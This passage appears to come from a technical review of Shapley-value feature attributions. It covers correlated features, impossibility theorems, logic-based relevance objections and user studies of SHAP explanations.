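Chen and colleagues hope to avoid the choice by rewriting models in terms of independent factors, since the two expectations then agree. In the running example, we could write income as 0.8 × education plus a remainder that is independent of education. The woman's remainder is 0.2, and the model becomes 1.6 × education + 2 × remainder, so both expectations give 1.6 to education and 0.4 to the remainder. We could equally well write education as 0.8 × income plus a remainder. The model is then 2 × income, and income receives both points. The analyst therefore has to choose the factors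 instead, and that choice determines where most of the credit goes.

Correlated features also cause trouble when the purpose is only to rank them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, or nearly copies of one another, because equally accurate models can rely on different copies. For example, the earlier models f = x₁ and g = x₂ use different copies of an applicant's pay. A ranking that matches each model has to reverse when the lender switches models, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models unless it ties the two features, and then it isn't complete. Conditional attributions produce this tie when the features are exact copies.

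The paper also estimates how unequal the attributions of two correlated features can be. For boosted trees, its theory gives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, or about 2.8 when ρ = 0.8. For a Lasso, which can drop one of the features entirely, the ratio has no upper limit.

### Why attributions can fail to predict small changes

The quadratic example is a case of a much more general result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attribution alone is enough to work out how the model responds to a small change in a feature. They cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

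The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method satisfies efficiency. A linear method, in the theorem's sense, treats a model without interactions as separate one-feature models. If f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), the first feature must get the same attribution as it would for f₁ alone. Interventional Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

When features are dependent, conditional Shapley values are complete but not linear in this sense. In the running example, the model has no interactions and education's part of it is zero, yet education receives 0.8 points. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover conditional values when features are dependent. This offers little reassurance, because conditional and interventional values are equal when features are independent, and the theorem then covers both.

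The theorem also makes two assumptions about the setting:

- Some of the background lies outside the small range in which the user wants to know how the model behaves. One person with a noticeably different value is enough.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any chosen way inside that range and to bend freely outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

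A one-feature example shows how the proof works. Let X be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and suppose we want to explain the prediction at x = 0 and learn how the model behaves between −0.2 and 0.2. In that range, model A returns x and model B returns −x. A rises with x and B falls, but both return 0 at x = 0 and average 0 over that range.

The rest of the line contains 80 per cent of the population. If both models average −1.25 there, their overall average is −1 and the attribution at x = 0 is 0 − (−1) = +1 for each. A user cannot tell from the +1 whether raising x would raise the output. If we change the average over that 80 per cent from −1.25 to +1.25, both attributions become −1, although neither model has changed near x = 0. The same example works with more features if both models ignore the others.

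Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is possible for any two kinds of behaviour and any attribution. They express the result in terms of a test that reads the attribution and decides which behaviour the model has. The test's sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right among models with one behaviour, and its specificity is the same for models with the other. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

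Tossing a coin instead of using the attribution gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no test based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

This describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for real models. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons for concern. The first comes from a family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. At x = 1, and for backgrounds in which the average of Xⁿ is between ½ and 1, the attribution and the model's slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of the models. For example, if n = 2, X has mean 0 and X² has mean 0.75, the attribution is a/4 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which has a probability of 31 per cent.

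They also tested trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks, chose 20 inputs, and moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. They checked how well the attributions predicted which direction would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Methods based on the model's behaviour near the input, including LIME and the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods did about as well as guessing on images.

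There are several ways around this result. In a linear model, a feature's effect has the same direction everywhere, so the attribution and whether the feature is above or below its average are enough to determine that direction. For very small changes, the gradient is enough. For larger ones, the user can run the model repeatedly with slightly different inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect whether a smooth model responds to any of ten features, with no false alarms and more than 90 per cent sensitivity. This answers the original question more directly than computing an attribution, which also takes many runs of the model.

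Bilodeau and colleagues prove that an attribution is not a reliable guide to how the model behaves at nearby inputs, though it still accounts for the gap between a prediction and the average. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem more broadly than the proof supports. They say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so disagreement among methods is unavoidable.

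Even comparing a prediction with the average has a drawback, as Kumar and colleagues point out, because the average may not be the prediction for any actual person. In the table of a hundred people, the model 2 × income predicts either 2 or −2 for each person, and the average is 0.

### Relevant features with no credit

Researchers who define explanations in terms of logic raise another objection. A sufficient set is a group of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the others take. It is minimal if dropping any member would remove the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

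*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) examines whether Shapley values respect this distinction. It uses brute-force search to find Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1, in which an irrelevant feature gets credit, outranks a relevant one, or gets credit while a relevant feature gets none. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) then proves that functions with at least one of these faults exist for any number of features.

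All these faults occur together in an example with four yes-or-no features. A lender approves new customers who pass check A, existing customers who pass check B, and anyone with a guarantor. The features are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. The applicant is a new customer who passed both checks and has no guarantor. Her output is 1, and the average output is 0.75.

Passing both checks guarantees approval whether or not she is a new customer. Being a new customer who passed check A also guarantees it. These are the only minimal sufficient sets, so every feature except the guarantor is relevant.

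| Feature | Her value | Relevant? | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed check A | yes | yes | +0.292 |
| Passed check B | yes | yes | +0.083 |
| New customer | yes | yes | 0 |
| Guarantor | no | no | −0.125 |

The attributions add up to 0.25, as they should. The interventional and conditional expectations agree because the features are independent, so a better way of drawing absent values would not change the table.

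A defender of Shapley values can explain each number. Learning that she is a new customer raises the expected output by 0.125 if we know only that she passed check A, and lowers it by the same amount if we know only that she passed check B, because check B no longer counts. These effects cancel in the average. Learning that she has no guarantor lowers her chance of approval from 75 to 50 per cent when nothing else is known, which is a good reason for a negative attribution. The Shapley value measures average changes in expectation, while relevance concerns guarantees, so the two can disagree without contradiction.

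The example still shows that a feature with an attribution of 0 can play a part in a decision. Whether the applicant was a new customer received an attribution of 0, but it determined which check the lender applied.

One repair keeps the Shapley formula but gives a coalition a value of 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the approval example, check A then receives 2/3, check B and being a new customer receive 1/6 each, and the guarantor receives 0. Every relevant feature now gets positive credit, and irrelevant features get none. However, a coalition that makes approval 99 per cent certain is worth 0, the same as one that gives no information about it. For a model with a numerical output, someone would also have to decide how close two predictions must be to count as the same.

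*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) mentions an alternative measure that Huang and Marques-Silva proposed to respect relevance, but says that its relation to Shapley values is unclear. It also claims that using Shapley values in high-risk settings will inevitably lead people to overlook important features. The mathematical results don't support a claim that strong. They show that misleading cases exist, and the paper reports that such cases are fairly common among Boolean classifiers, but experiments are needed to find out how people respond to an explanation.

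### What people do with the explanations

Most of the newest studies measure how people rate SHAP explanations. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) compares TreeSHAP explanations for models whose features were chosen partly for being easy to understand with those for models whose features were chosen only for being informative. Paid participants rated the explanations in September 2026. Such ratings can help a designer choose features, but they don't measure whether anyone makes better decisions.

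*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, from April 2026, measured decisions as well as opinions, and compared different ways of making a feature absent. Its 37 participants, some professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets. They saw the model's score, with or without a Shapley explanation, and decided whether the case was risky. The layout was always the same, and participants didn't know which of eight versions of the Shapley value they were seeing.

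None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. The table gives odds ratios relative to seeing no explanation, where 1 means no difference.

| Source of absent values | Correct decision | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Average values as baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 |

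None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The odds of reporting higher confidence were 58 per cent greater with the conditional version than with no explanation, and this increase was significant. The paper advises caution with conditional explanations because of the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

These results have two limitations. First, the accuracy estimates are imprecise. The estimate for the conditional version is compatible with an odds ratio anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.4, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Second, the attributions came from a neural network trained to imitate a slower calculation. The network picked the same top feature as that calculation in 80 per cent of cases for the interventional version but only 63 per cent for the conditional one, so some analysts may have been responding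 to errors in the conditional attributions.

The study also tested common automated measures of explanation quality. Measures such as faithfulness, which tracks how quickly the model becomes uncertain as its most important features are removed, were not associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the usual assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use.

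Two other recent studies each used only one kind of SHAP explanation, so neither helps in choosing between expectations. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), ten novices and ten experts used a no-code tool to generate and interpret explanations, including Kernel SHAP, and the study measured usability and satisfaction. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), online participants judged 15 students' records with help from a model. The researchers limited the model's training so that it was about as accurate as participants in a preliminary study, who were right slightly less than 70 per cent of the time. This left enough cases in which either the person or the model was wrong.

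Older studies also provide little evidence that the explanations help people catch mistakes. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists using the SHAP package. Many misunderstood what its charts represented but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use. A 2019 experiment by Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP explanations helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.
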